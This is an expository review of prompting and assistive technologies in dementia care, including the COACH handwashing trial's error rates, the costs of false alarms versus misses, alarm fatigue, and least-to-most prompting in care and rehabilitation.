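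Finally, a person may say yes without meaning it, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. Researchers who interview people with intellectual disabilities often check for it by asking about the same thing in opposite ways. Someone who says yes to both "Shall I turn the light off?" and "Shall I leave the light on?" hasn't expressed a preference. People with dementia may also agree out of politeness or to hide that they have lost track of the conversation. Young and colleagues note that older adults tend to talk to spoken dialogue systems as they would to people, adding "please" and "thank you", but this doesn't show that they agree to offers they don't want.

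The test by Hamill and colleagues couldn't detect acquiescence because the researchers told participants which outcome to aim for, but the prototype's design shows how acquiescence could do harm. The prototype asks its questions in a preset order that installers can change, so that it asks someone living at home about an ambulance first and a nursing-home resident about the nursing desk first. A user who agrees to everything would get whichever option came first, and the confirmation question wouldn't catch the mistake because they would say yes to that too.

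### Repeated questions

People can also become habituated to a question they have heard many times and stop paying attention to it. Participants in Hamill and colleagues' test got used to the prototype so quickly that they often began to answer before it had finished speaking. The prototype missed those answers because its microphone was still off, so the researchers planned to let users interrupt. That would help someone in pain, but it would also let a user approve an action before hearing what it was.

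A stove guard's beeping gives people a reason to press the button without checking the hob. In one study that James and Clark reviewed, people found the beeping "annoying" but felt they had to live with it. On Innohome's guard, pressing the sensor during a heat warning both prevents the shut-off and makes the sensor less sensitive. This is useful if the cook has checked the pan and found nothing wrong, but a cook who presses out of habit makes the guard less sensitive without knowing whether the pan is safe. The research on stove guards gives reason to expect this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

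### Designing for users who don't answer

Mihailidis and colleagues avoided these problems by building COACH, a system that doesn't depend on replies. They assumed that explicit answers were too much to expect. Their trial didn't test this assumption, because it compared COACH with a caregiver's ordinary help and not with a version that asked questions and waited for replies.

Some of COACH's prompts are worded as questions, such as "Can you turn the water on?" Because COACH never touches the tap itself, the person can refuse by doing nothing, even if they don't know they have a veto. A stove guard, by contrast, cuts the power if the cook does nothing. But COACH can easily treat a refusal as a failure to understand and respond with a more detailed prompt. The trial still relied on a caregiver to watch from the hallway and step in if the participant became upset.

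The position of Mihailidis and colleagues is a good reason not to make a person's safety depend on an answer, but a weaker reason never to ask. Many people in the early stages of dementia can answer questions, and asking does little harm if the system does something safe when the person doesn't answer.

### Simpler questions, visible refusals and earlier choices

A system can keep asking by making its questions easier to answer. When Hamill and colleagues played recorded speech with a vocabulary of 79 words over the noise of a kettle, their software recognised about half of it. When nine young adults said only "yes" or "no", it recognised 98 of 108 words, including every word spoken in a quiet room. The comparison is inexact because one test used recordings and the other live voices, and neither test measured how well users understood the questions. Yes/no questions are also the most vulnerable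 to acquiescence. If the system offers two named options, such as tea or coffee, a user who tends to agree can't answer just by saying yes, but the answer is harder for software to recognise and the user has to remember both options.

A system or caregiver can also look for refusal in what a person does. In *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care*, Liougas and Grigorovich describe a composite case, based on their research, of an 83-year-old care home resident with moderate dementia. His daughter agrees to a wristband that tracks his location. At first he seems to like it because it looks like a watch. After a few days he starts sliding it off, and later he turns away, shakes his head, clasps his hands and breathes rapidly when staff try to put it on him. The staff move it to his ankle, where he is less likely to notice it. Liougas and Grigorovich argue that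 the staff should have treated his behaviour as a refusal and reconsidered the wristband with him and his daughter.

The case suggests that behaviour is better evidence of refusal than of agreement. The man's early acceptance was weak evidence of agreement, because he thought the wristband was a watch. His later distress was stronger evidence of refusal. He might have objected only to a tight strap, but either way the staff had a reason to take it off and find out. A system can misread refusals just as it can misread goals, and stopping is not always safe. Safera's guard makes physical refusal almost impossible, because if someone takes the sensor off its bracket, the cooker stops working until they put it back. This prevents people from disabling the guard by accident, but it also means that someone who doesn't want the guard can't cook.

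A system can also ask earlier, when the person has time to think and is better able to answer. With Hunches, for example, customers choose in advance which actions Alexa can take automatically. Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off* explains that suggestions are on by default and that users can stop the feature by saying "Disable Hunches". To do so, they have to remember that the feature exists. Users of the prototype emergency system name in advance the neighbours, friends or relatives it may call, and those people must also agree. Users then have fewer questions to answer during an emergency.

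Choosing the right moment to ask is difficult. Professionals in the research that James and Clark reviewed thought offering a stove guard too soon could offend people who still cooked safely. When the offer came too late, people saw the guard as an odd object that got in the way of cooking, and some stopped using the stove. People who agree early may also forget that they did. A man who accepted a stove guard two years ago may no longer know why his dinner keeps going cold, and whether his agreement still counts depends partly on his capacity to decide.

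## What wrong and missed interventions cost

Mihailidis and colleagues tested COACH in 2008, counting its false alarms and misses and noting how people reacted to each. The trial was small, but its figures are enough to work out which kind of error did more harm.

### The handwashing trial

Six residents of a long-term care home in Toronto, aged 73 to 92, took part in the study. Five had moderate dementia and one had severe dementia. Each was due to complete 40 handwashing sessions, one every weekday for eight weeks. The researchers ran ten sessions without COACH, then ten with it, and repeated the sequence.

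A caregiver helped as she normally would in the phases without COACH. When COACH was in use, she stayed in the hallway unless the participant needed her. Participants scored a point for each of five steps they completed without her help: turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying. Steps completed after a prompt from COACH also counted.

Among the five people with moderate dementia, the average score rose from 4.4 to 4.9 out of 5. They also needed the caregiver less often. The paper's abstract reports 60% fewer interactions with the caregiver, but its results table reports 66%. Participants' individual averages imply a fall from about 1.7 interactions per session to 0.7, which supports the lower figure. Performance dropped when the researchers withdrew COACH and recovered when they brought it back, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

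Two of the five participants already washed their hands almost perfectly, and most of the gain came from two others. A 92-year-old woman went from completing 4.1 steps to 5 and stopped needing the caregiver, who had intervened about twice a session. An 81-year-old man went from 3.6 steps to 4.5. The woman with severe dementia improved from 0.4 steps to 1.3, but she needed about 15 interactions per session with or without COACH. Her condition worsened during the trial. She completed a step after five of 33 correct prompts in the first COACH phase and after none of 40 in the second.

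The prompts may not explain all of the improvement. Over the two COACH phases, the five people with moderate dementia completed about 46 more steps without the caregiver than their earlier scores would predict, but only 25 steps in response to correct prompts. One possible reason is that COACH waited longer than most caregivers would, and participants sometimes carried on by themselves after a pause. The trial had no phase in which the caregiver left the room and COACH stayed silent, so it can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of giving people more time.

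### Why half the prompts were wrong

The researchers classified 750 outcomes across all six participants.

| | Soap | Other four steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 62 | 85 | 147 |
| Misses | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| False alarms | 107 | 45 | 152 |
| Correct rejections | 69 | 364 | 433 |

Participants needed help 165 times, and COACH missed 18 of these (a miss rate of 10.9%). They didn't need help 585 times, but COACH prompted them anyway in 152 of those cases (a false-alarm rate of 26.0%). So only 147 of its 299 prompts (49%) were warranted.

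The share of warranted prompts is this low because participants were doing fine about three and a half times as often as they were stuck. COACH prompted them on nine-tenths of the occasions when they were stuck and a quarter of those when they were fine, which produced slightly more unwarranted prompts than warranted ones. For 90% of its prompts to be warranted, with the same number of hits, COACH would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%.

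Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a prompting system works. COACH was right 77% of the time. A system that never prompted anyone would have helped nobody, but it would have been right in 585 of the 750 cases, or 78%.

Most of the false alarms were prompts to use the soap, and 59 of these 107 soap prompts came after the person had finished all five steps. The designers had deliberately made COACH's estimate drift back towards "unwashed" a few seconds after it classified someone's hands as clean, so that it could recover from a mistake. COACH therefore told people who took a long time to dry their hands to use the soap again. The researchers planned to make the next version stop once it was confident enough that the hands were clean and dry. Excluding those 59 prompts, 61% of COACH's prompts were warranted.

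### How people reacted

False alarms irritated and confused some participants. When COACH wrongly prompted one 87-year-old woman, she often asked what she had done and then told it to "Shut up". False alarms could also make later correct prompts less useful, because confused or frustrated participants were less likely to finish washing even when prompted correctly.

Participants reacted to only 16 of the 152 false alarms, but those reactions often made things worse. Someone who put soap on clean hands had to rinse and dry them again, which created more chances for mistakes, and the caregiver usually had to help. The 81-year-old man responded to 34% of all prompts, the highest rate in the group. He benefited from the correct prompts, but the false alarms often sent him back to earlier steps.

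After a miss, the participant usually couldn't finish the task alone, even if COACH later gave the right prompt. COACH often called the caregiver. This took up her time and made the participant somewhat less independent, but it tended to frustrate participants less than a false alarm did.

An 89-year-old woman regularly skipped the soap and didn't follow prompts to use it from COACH, an automated handwashing assistant, often replying, "No thank you, I don't want to." She would use it only when a person prompted her. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes one of her sessions. COACH gave a spoken prompt and, about 20 seconds later, a prompt with a video. She responded to neither, so COACH called the caregiver, who pointed at the soap, and the woman used it.

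Judged by what she wanted, both prompts may have been false alarms, in which case even fewer than 49% of COACH's prompts were warranted. Her results are also hard to interpret, because she has a perfect score for steps completed without the caregiver in the COACH phases but needed the caregiver about twice a session.

Later in the same session, COACH prompted her to turn the water on, and then off, just as she was starting to do each herself. It counted both prompts as successes. Hoey and colleagues comment that it "may be giving itself too much credit". A system that learns from such cases could start prompting people who don't need it.

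### Which error cost more

If all false alarms were equally harmful and all misses were equally harmful, the 152 false alarms did more total harm than the 18 misses unless one miss was at least 152/18 (about 8.4) times as harmful as one false alarm.

For the participants, a missed intervention probably wasn't that much worse than a wrong one, since it frustrated them less and both errors could end with the caregiver taking over. A caregiver with several other people to look after might think it was that much worse. Without the 59 soap prompts that came after people had finished, the ratio would have been about 5.2.

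This ratio helps a designer decide which error to reduce first, but it doesn't settle whether COACH was worth using. COACH gave 147 warranted prompts (hits) and 152 unwarranted ones (false alarms), so its prompts were worthwhile overall if a hit did slightly more good than a false alarm did harm. But participants completed the step after only 30 of the hits. If the other 117 achieved nothing, each of those 30 had to do about five times as much good as a false alarm did harm.

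Hoey and colleagues had to put values on these outcomes before COACH's trial. They set a large reward for a finished handwash and a penalty for every prompt. The penalty was larger for detailed prompts, which they thought would make people feel less independent, and for prompts to people who seemed aware of what they were doing. In simulations using these values, COACH's method scored 4.9 on average, compared with 0.9 for never intervening and −97 for always calling the caregiver. Never intervening did slightly better than COACH for the least impaired and most aware simulated users. The ranking could also change if a family valued the outcomes differently.

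### A hob left on and a wrong dose

The balance changes when errors are more serious or harder to reverse.

| | Handwashing prompt | Hob shut-off | Prompt to take medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a false intervention | Irritation and repeated steps | A spoiled meal | A possible double dose |
| Can it be reversed? | Usually, within minutes | Usually, sometimes with help | Not easily, once swallowed |
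| Harm from a missed intervention | Dirty hands or a call to the caregiver | A possible fire | A late or skipped dose |
| Can it be reversed? | Yes | Not if the fire spreads | Often, depending on the medicine |

If a stove guard with COACH's error rates monitored 10,000 cooking sessions, ten of them dangerous, it would catch about nine of the dangers, miss one and cut the power needlessly about 2,600 times. False alarms would do more total harm than misses unless a missed danger was about 2,400 times as bad as a needless shut-off. The guard would be better than no guard only if each danger it averted outweighed about 290 needless shut-offs. A fatal fire is easily bad enough to exceed both ratios, but a burnt pan doesn't reach even the lower one.

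The average level of danger matters a great deal, but there is little evidence on it. James and Clark report that people aged 65 and over accounted for 47% of fire deaths in England in the year to March 2023, but the national figures don't record who had dementia. Studies of hospital admissions for fire burns found that people with dementia were no more likely than others to be admitted, perhaps because many no longer cook. Healthcare professionals have overestimated the risk of fire for people with dementia by at least half, and they say they worry more about the severity of a fire than its likelihood. But a cooking accident can have lasting consequences even if nobody is hurt. Some family carers said their relative had moved into residential care after putting a plastic kettle on a gas hob.

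Needless shut-offs can also do more harm than spoiling a meal. One device in the research that James and Clark reviewed caused a gas leak. Devices cut the power after 30 minutes on average, and one person with dementia set an egg timer as a reminder to turn the stove back on, an extra memory task created by a device meant to make up for poor memory.

The harm from a sensor's mistake can depend on what the device controls. *Telecaregiving for Dementia*, a review of technology for carers, reports that automatic lights worked as intended, although pets sometimes set them off. Turning on a light by mistake does little harm. Gagnon-Roy and colleagues studied a cooking assistant, and some of the people with brain injuries who tested it worried that its sensors would mistake a pet for a person. That mistake could matter much more if it affected when the stove turned off.

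With medicine, a wrong intervention is often harder to reverse than a missed one. Suppose a system doesn't detect that a man has taken his insulin and tells him to take it. A second dose could lower his blood sugar dangerously, and he can't undo it. If the system fails to remind him, he or someone else may notice in time to correct the mistake. The threshold probability for telling him to take a dose should therefore be high, while the threshold for turning off an unattended hob should be low. But missing a dose of some medicines, such as certain epilepsy drugs, can also be dangerous, so no single threshold suits every medicine.

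In *A Smart Technology Intervention in the Homes of People with Mental Illness*, two users of an automatic medication dispenser said they no longer missed doses. Their reports are encouraging about missed doses, but they don't show how often such a device would lead someone to take a dose they shouldn't.

A system can also choose a response that is easier to reverse. It could ask the man to check whether today's compartment is empty before it mentions taking insulin. At the hob, it could lower the heat before it cuts the power.

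### Who pays for each error

At the sink, false alarms mostly burdened the participant, while much of the burden of a miss fell on the caregiver. At the stove, both errors may burden the caregiver. The user may need a caregiver's help to restart the stove after the cooking assistant tested by Gagnon-Roy and colleagues turns it off. Neighbours at risk from a fire have no say in how cautious the device is.

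When a stove guard shuts off the stove needlessly, the user is left with a cold dinner, but a fire it fails to prevent could bring its maker a lawsuit and bad publicity. The maker therefore has a reason to set the threshold for a shutoff lower than the user would. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same tendency in safety-critical workplaces, where alarm thresholds are usually set very low to miss as few serious events as possible, and most alarms turn out to be false.

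Hospitals may use alarms more when they have to pay for patients' falls. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of alarms that alert staff when someone at risk of falling starts to get up. In 2008, the US agency that runs Medicare stopped reimbursing hospitals for the costs of inpatient falls. The review found no studies of these alarms in US hospitals from the decade before the change and 13 from the decade after. The number of studies is only an indirect sign of how much hospitals used alarms, but staff also said that fear of blame led them to use alarms they doubted were effective. At some hospitals, every patient had an alarm until staff judged them safe to walk alone.

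In interviews, patients spoke much more of feeling offended, restricted or watched by the alarms than of feeling reassured, although survey responses were more positive. The alarms may not have prevented many falls either. In a recent Australian trial on 18 wards, using alarms heavily didn't lead to significantly fewer falls than reducing or eliminating their use. Some care homes had policies that discouraged alarms, so staff had less reason to fear the consequences if a resident without one fell.

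### Caregivers who stop responding

False alarms can also cause missed interventions, because people who hear too many may respond slowly or not at all. This effect, called alarm fatigue, is a risk for any system that relies on calling a person when its own help fails.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. On the general ward, 1% of the alarms about a patient's condition called for any action. When a patient's monitors had produced fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, nurses outside the room took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond to a potentially critical alarm. The estimated time rose to 11.5 minutes after 30 to 79 needless alarms and 15.6 minutes after 80 or more. The study was too small to adjust for other explanations,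 such as how busy the nurses were.

Slow responses to alarms don't always mean that staff have stopped paying attention. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that in later research, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to alarms, but less than one minute when an alarm needed action. The nurses may have been good at recognising which alarms mattered.

*Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia* (Hall et al., 2017) describes a similar mixture of judgement and avoidance in three UK homes. Staff often seemed to ignore alarms from bed sensors and pressure mats. One nurse explained that staff knew whose alarm was likely to go off, and didn't bother to look if that resident wasn't in their room. Some staff also left dead batteries in their pagers or claimed that the pagers were broken. Managers had chosen to send every alarm to the whole building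 so that everyone would know about possible incidents, but acknowledged that this could make staff complacent.

*Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes* reports that nursing assistants took more than five minutes to respond to call lights about half the time. When nobody came, some residents got out of bed or a chair and went to the door to ask for help, which could be dangerous for someone at risk of falling.

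A relative at home may find it harder than a nurse to judge which alerts matter. One carer interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* liked having movement sensors in the home but had trouble interpreting their data when more than one person was there. Users also tire of alarms, and a device they put away can no longer help them. *Does assistive technology contribute to safety among home-dwelling older adults?* reports that some people with dementia put devices in drawers to escape the noise and then forgot that they had them.

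Because of alarm fatigue, a less sensitive system can sometimes protect people better. Suppose a stove guard detects 90% of dangers but sends so many false alerts that the user's daughter acts on only 60% of all alerts. She responds to 54% of the dangers. If a less sensitive guard detects only 80% but she acts on 95% of its alerts, she responds to 76%. These figures are invented, and the evidence on how strongly people react to false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to heed warnings, and others in which they made little difference.

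Another option is to reserve the most disruptive alerts for the most serious dangers. The trial plan for *The TECH@HOME study, a technological intervention to reduce caregiver burden* allows audible alarms in the home only for dangers such as fires and water leaks, and only as the person with dementia and their family choose. The researchers ruled out all other sounds because these might frighten or confuse people.

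## Least-to-most prompting in rehabilitation and care

Caregivers often can't tell how much help someone needs until they have offered some. In least-to-most prompting, the caregiver starts with the weakest prompt and gives a stronger one only if the person doesn't respond or makes a mistake. This way, an unneeded prompt does less harm because it is usually only a few words. Teachers and caregivers used this method before COACH and other automated assistants adopted versions of it.

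### How the method works

The helper begins by dividing the task into small steps, which psychologists call a task analysis. At each step, the helper follows the same sequence:

1. Wait for a fixed interval, so that the person can act without a prompt.
2. If the person does nothing or makes a mistake, give the weakest prompt.
3. Wait for the same interval again.
4. If the person still does nothing or makes a mistake, give the next stronger prompt, and continue until they complete the step.
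5. At the next step, go back to waiting without a prompt.

The strongest prompt should reliably produce the right response. *System of Least Prompts* (What Works Clearinghouse, 2018), a US government review of research on the method, calls it the controlling prompt. The weaker prompts depend on the task. *RECALL prompting hierarchy improves responsiveness for autistic children* (Bosley, Loveall and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for reading picture books with six young children who had language delays. The adult asked a question about the story, then repeated it with three picture cards as possible answers, then with two, then with only the correct one. If the child still didn't answer, the adult moved the child's hand to the card. The adult waited ten seconds at each level before giving more help.

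### An example: brushing teeth

The Shriver Center's *Toothbrushing Task Analysis* (2020) is a form on which a helper records whether someone did each step independently or with assistance. The steps start with getting out the toothbrush and toothpaste, wetting the brush, and applying the toothpaste, followed by brushing one set of tooth surfaces at a time. Suppose a woman with dementia has wet her toothbrush and is standing still with it in her hand. The table shows how a helper could use the four levels of prompt taught to care staff in *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* (Hanniffy and Kelly, 2025).

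| Level | What the helper does | What the woman still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Waits | Remember the next step, find the toothpaste and apply it |
| Verbal | Says "Put some toothpaste on your brush" | Find the toothpaste and apply it |
| Verbal and gesture | Repeats the words and points at the tube | Pick up the tube and apply the toothpaste |
| Model | Shows her how, using another brush and tube | Copy the movements |
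| Physical | Guides her hands as she squeezes the tube | Move her hands with the helper's |

If she picks up the tube when the helper points at it, the helper stops prompting and lets her finish. When it is time to brush her upper teeth, the helper waits again instead of starting with a gesture. If she squeezes the toothpaste onto her hand, the helper gives the next prompt immediately.

As in Wherton's study of people with dementia in their own kitchens, the level of prompt that works is an unreliable clue to the person's difficulty. If only a demonstration works, the person may have forgotten how to make the movements, or may just have needed a few more seconds.

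Hanniffy and Kelly set the interval between prompts at three seconds, so a helper could go from the first verbal prompt to guiding the person's hands after only nine seconds of waiting. Wherton didn't count a pause as a problem until it had lasted five seconds. Three seconds may therefore be too short for some people with dementia, and Hanniffy and Kelly didn't test a longer interval.

### From special education to dementia care

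Least-to-most prompting comes from teaching people with intellectual disabilities. *Teaching janitorial skills to the mentally retarded* (1978) reports on six adolescents who learned to clean a school restroom. For 161 of the small actions in this task, the trainers had four prompts, ordered from least to most direct, and used a more direct one only when a student failed with less help. The students learned quickly, remembered the skills and could also clean a second restroom.

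Special educators often call least-to-most prompting the system of least prompts. In 1988, Doyle, Wolery, Ault and Gast reviewed the research on it in *System of Least Prompts: A Literature Review of Procedural Parameters*. As the title suggests, they were interested in both how researchers had set up the procedure and whether it worked.

The evidence for least-to-most prompting is weaker than its long history suggests. The What Works Clearinghouse found 33 studies from 1990 to 2017 that tested it with children and students with intellectual disabilities. Only seven met its standards, all with reservations, and they included 19 students in total. To draw a conclusion about any one type of outcome, such as independent living skills, the reviewers required at least five acceptable studies by three separate research teams, with a total of 20 participants or classrooms. No outcome met this requirement,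 so they drew no conclusion about whether the method works.

*Increasing Engagement in Daily Activities by Older Adults with Dementia* (Engelman, Altus and Mathews, 1999) applied this kind of prompting to dementia care. Nursing assistants used prompts and praise to encourage five people with dementia to take part in everyday activities, and all five became more engaged.

*Brief Training to Promote the Use of Less Intrusive Prompts* (Engelman, Altus and colleagues, 2003) describes how two nursing assistants dressed three residents of a seven-bed dementia unit before and after a short course. Before the course, the assistants did nearly everything for the residents. Afterward, they gave graduated prompts and praised the residents' efforts. The researchers concluded that nursing assistants can help people with dementia take an active part in their own care.

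Many nursing home residents could probably do more for themselves than they do. *An Innovative Simulator-Enhanced Training Program to Improve Dressing Assistance in Nursing Homes* cites research in which 75% of residents whom staff had been dressing could dress more independently when staff gave the right level of help. Researchers use the term "excess disability" for the difference between what people do and what their illness still allows them to do.

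Some relatives use similar methods at home. Carparelli, Oyebode and Riley (2025), in *Family carers and the provision of person-centred dementia care*, interviewed 30 people caring for a spouse or partner with dementia. Some put medication where their partner would see it instead of telling them to take it. This is a weaker prompt than a spoken one, because the partner has to notice the medication and work out what to do. One woman talked her husband through getting dressed for months before she began to help him physically. Others had taken over tasks that their partner could still partly do, and one said this was "quicker and easier" than standing over him.

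### Alternatives to least-to-most prompting

Most-to-least prompting reverses the order. The helper might begin by guiding the woman's hands, then only demonstrate, then only point, and finally give no prompt. She makes few mistakes, but for a while she may get more help than she needs.

With time delay, the helper uses a single prompt that reliably works and changes how long to wait before giving it. The helper gives the prompt immediately at first, then later waits for either a fixed number of seconds or gradually longer periods so the person can act first. Jones Ault, Wolery and colleagues (1988) compared time delay with least-to-most prompting in *Comparison of response prompting procedures in teaching numeral identification to autistic subjects*. Two students learned 16 numerals, and a third didn't learn any with either method.

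Time delay is common when the skill is new. *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands*, a 2026 review, covers programmes that teach people to ask for what they want, often to replace harmful or disruptive behaviour. In one main type of programme, 68% of applications used time delay, 12% used least-to-most prompting and 9% used most-to-least. These figures show what researchers chose, which may not be what works best.

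Errorless learning is a broader approach that aims to prevent mistakes during learning. A therapist might demonstrate each step, discourage guessing and intervene as soon as a mistake seems likely. Most-to-least prompting and time delay can serve this purpose, whereas least-to-most prompting allows for some mistakes.

The choice between least-to-most and most-to-least prompting depends mainly on whether the person still has the skill. Hanniffy and Kelly recommend most-to-least for people who don't have it and least-to-most for people who do but need help to use it. A woman who has brushed her teeth for 70 years may need only a word to get started. If her family buys her an electric toothbrush with an unfamiliar button, she has to learn to use the button, and she may not understand a spoken hint.

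If someone needs physical guidance for all ten steps of a task, the four-level procedure gives them 30 prompts that fail and at least 90 seconds of waiting, which could discourage them. If someone can do all ten steps alone, most-to-least prompting starts by guiding their hands through movements they don't need help with, which could teach them to wait for help. The same person may also need different methods for different steps, and may lose a skill from one year to the next.

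### Whether mistakes do lasting harm

The main objection to least-to-most prompting in dementia is that people may learn their own mistakes. People normally use explicit memory, the conscious memory of events and facts, to notice a mistake and avoid repeating it. Dementia often damages explicit memory, while implicit memory, which supports habits and practised movements, can be less affected. Someone who puts hand cream on a toothbrush may forget that it was a mistake but become more likely to reach for the hand cream the next day.

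Much of the evidence for this objection comes from experiments with words. *Memory rehabilitation* describes a standard design in which some participants see the letters "BR" and guess the word, while others are told immediately that it is "BREAD". Participants who guess wrong can later remember their guess instead of the right word. According to *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term and Prospective Memory*, people with severe memory impairments learned more words from a list when they didn't have to guess, and case studies found similar benefits for learning names and facts.

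Preventing mistakes can also deprive people of practice at remembering. Middleton and Schwartz, in *Errorless Learning and Spaced Retrieval in Cognitive Rehabilitation*, explain that the most common form of errorless learning stops people from trying to recall the answer. Hanniffy and Kelly argue that the effort required by least-to-most prompting can itself help people with dementia learn.

Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues (2017) tested the objection with everyday tasks in *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia*. They recruited 161 people with mild to moderate dementia who lived at home in Germany. Each person and their therapist chose two tasks that the person could no longer do independently, such as making a phone call or finding a television programme. They practised these tasks in nine one-hour sessions over eight weeks.

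Half the participants practised by errorless learning. The other half used trial and error, trying each task for ten minutes without help unless they became upset. The therapist then asked open questions, next reminded them of the goal and what they had done so far, and finally gave clear instructions. This resembles least-to-most prompting, although the participants had much longer to try each task before getting help.

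Assessors who didn't know which method each person had used rated videos of the tasks on a scale of 1 to 7. Both groups improved, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. After 16 weeks, the errorless group averaged 4.4 on one task and 4.3 on the other, and the trial-and-error group averaged 4.1 and 4.4. The errorless group had started lower, at 3.0 and 3.1 compared with 3.5 and 3.9, so its raw gains were larger. After 26 weeks, the groups were within 0.2 points of each other on both tasks.

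This is good evidence that mistakes don't usually ruin learning for people with mild to moderate dementia. It is less informative about severe dementia, which the trial excluded. Voigt-Radloff and colleagues cite an earlier review by Clare and Jones, who argued that errorless learning may be particularly useful for people with severe memory impairments. Clare and Jones found mixed results in early and moderate dementia.

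The objection is probably weaker still when the person already has the skill. A few mistakes with toothpaste are unlikely to outweigh decades of correct practice, and in least-to-most prompting the helper responds to each mistake immediately. But some mistakes are dangerous even if they never become habits. If there is a bottle of bleach by the sink, the helper should move it before waiting to see what the woman picks up.

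### Training staff to hold back

Hanniffy and Kelly worked with three healthcare assistants at a respite centre, where people with dementia stay for two weeks to give their families a break. The assistants had worked there for about 14 years on average. They learned to use least-to-most prompting when helping residents to stand up, drink and brush their teeth. The training consisted of explanations, demonstrations and role play, then feedback after each observed session with a resident.

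The researchers staggered the start of training, so one assistant began while the others carried on as usual. If each assistant improves only after their own training begins, the training is a more likely cause than some other change at the centre. The table gives the range across the three assistants. The effect size is the improvement divided by the standard deviation of the assistant's scores before training.

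| Task | Steps handled correctly before training | Steps handled correctly during training | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 37–52% | 80–83% | 5.39–9.38 |
| Drinking | 36–73% | 83–92% | 3.27–8.55 |
| Brushing teeth | 52–77% | 94–100% | 5.99–12.93 |

These effect sizes are from the paper's abstract, and a few differ from those in its main text. They aren't comparable to effect sizes from clinical trials, which are much smaller (0.8 usually counts as large). The largest, 12.93, is for an assistant who improved from 53% to 98% at helping with toothbrushing. The assistant's earlier scores had varied only between 50% and 56%, so even a modest improvement would have produced a large effect size.

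Two weeks after training, with no further feedback, the assistants handled an average of 93% of steps correctly. This average comes from nine observations, one for each assistant on each task, and the lowest score was 75%. The assistants scored between 70% and 100% when they helped residents eat and put on a jumper, two tasks the training hadn't covered. Hanniffy and Kelly didn't observe those tasks before the training, so it isn't clear how much the assistants improved at them.

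Hanniffy and Kelly measured how staff behaved and recorded no data on whether residents did more for themselves, partly because the assistants worked with different residents as people came and went. An assistant got credit for a step if the resident did it alone, but also if the resident did nothing and the assistant gave the prompts in the right order with the right pauses, so an assistant could score 100% even if the resident did none of the toothbrushing steps.

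One assistant said afterwards that residents "can do more than I thought", which is encouraging but is one person's impression. Another expected the method to take longer, and a third planned to use it "if I have time". Hanniffy and Kelly point out that managers may praise staff who finish many tasks quickly and criticise those who give residents time to try. Training won't change this unless managers also allow staff more time.

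### Knowing what the person wants to do

Least-to-most prompting assumes the helper knows which task the person is doing and that the person wants to do it. These assumptions were reasonable in the German trial because participants helped choose their tasks. *The Use of an Errorless Learning Application to Support Re-Learning*, a study of people with Korsakoff syndrome (a severe memory disorder), also based its tasks on what patients wanted.

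In routine care, the assumption is less safe. Hanniffy and Kelly counted help with drinking only when a resident had asked for a drink and accepted it. They counted toothbrushing if a resident brushed "when directed to do so", whether or not the resident had shown a wish to. If a woman keeps her mouth closed because she doesn't want to brush her teeth, a helper who follows the procedure can mistake her refusal for a need for more help, as COACH can. COACH only speaks or shows a video, but the last step of the helper's procedure is to take hold of her hand.

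Resistance to mouth care in dementia is common enough to have its own research literature. But *Reducing care-resistant behavior in oral hygiene* (2011) notes that studies of training for nursing assistants had mostly measured the oral health of residents who had no significant cognitive impairment or didn't obviously resist care. Hanniffy and Kelly suggest studying whether giving people more independence affects how often they refuse personal care.

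A person may also start a task willingly and then forget what it was for. *Understanding the Impact of Mild Episodic Memory Difficulties on Everyday Tasks* (Tassoni, Cutrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory that memory impairment makes the goals of everyday tasks fade too early, so people leave out steps. A reminder of the goal, like the one in some of COACH's prompts, could help the woman at this point and give her a chance to say that she came in for something else.

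If the helper has to guess the goal, each failed prompt is evidence that the guess was wrong. Suppose a helper is 80% sure that the woman wants to brush her teeth. If she does, each prompt has a 50% chance of working, even if earlier ones have failed. If she wants to do something else, no prompt will work. After the spoken prompt fails, the probability that she wants to brush her teeth falls to 67%. It falls to 50% after the gesture fails and to 33% after the demonstration fails. The next step in the procedure is to guide her hands, although by then she probably doesn't want to brush her teeth. If they had agreed on the task beforehand and the helper had started 99% sure, the probability after the same three failures would still be about 93%, and physical help would be much easier to justify.

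## Prompting levels in automated assistants

A person who uses least-to-most prompting can judge from moment to moment whether to wait, speak or point. An automated assistant needs a rule for making this choice in every situation it might encounter. COACH's developers wrote such a rule for handwashing and then rebuilt it twice.

### Three versions of COACH

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, by Boger, Poupart and colleagues, describes the first prototype, which had three spoken prompts for each step. The general prompt for the tap was "Please turn on the water". The specific prompt added the person's name and told them to put their hands on the tap in front of them. Programmers wrote fixed rules for when to prompt and how strongly. In a trial, ten people with moderate to severe dementia completed about 25% more steps without a caregiver when they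 used the prototype. But the rules treated every camera reading as correct, and the developers couldn't tailor the prompting to individual users.

The second version replaced the rules with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model for choosing a sequence of actions whose results are uncertain. It had 20 possible actions: 18 prompts (three levels for each of six steps), continuing to watch, and calling the caregiver. The designers estimated how likely each action was to lead to each result and how good each result would be. An algorithm then calculated the best action for every situation. The designers still assumed that COACH would always identify the situation correctly.

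The third version dropped that assumption by using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It also estimated three things about the person that a camera can't see: their level of dementia, their awareness (whether they knew what they were doing) and their responsiveness (which kinds of prompt they would respond to). Hoey and colleagues equipped it with short spoken prompts, more detailed spoken prompts and videos. This was the version tested in the eight-week trial, where about half the prompts were unwarranted.

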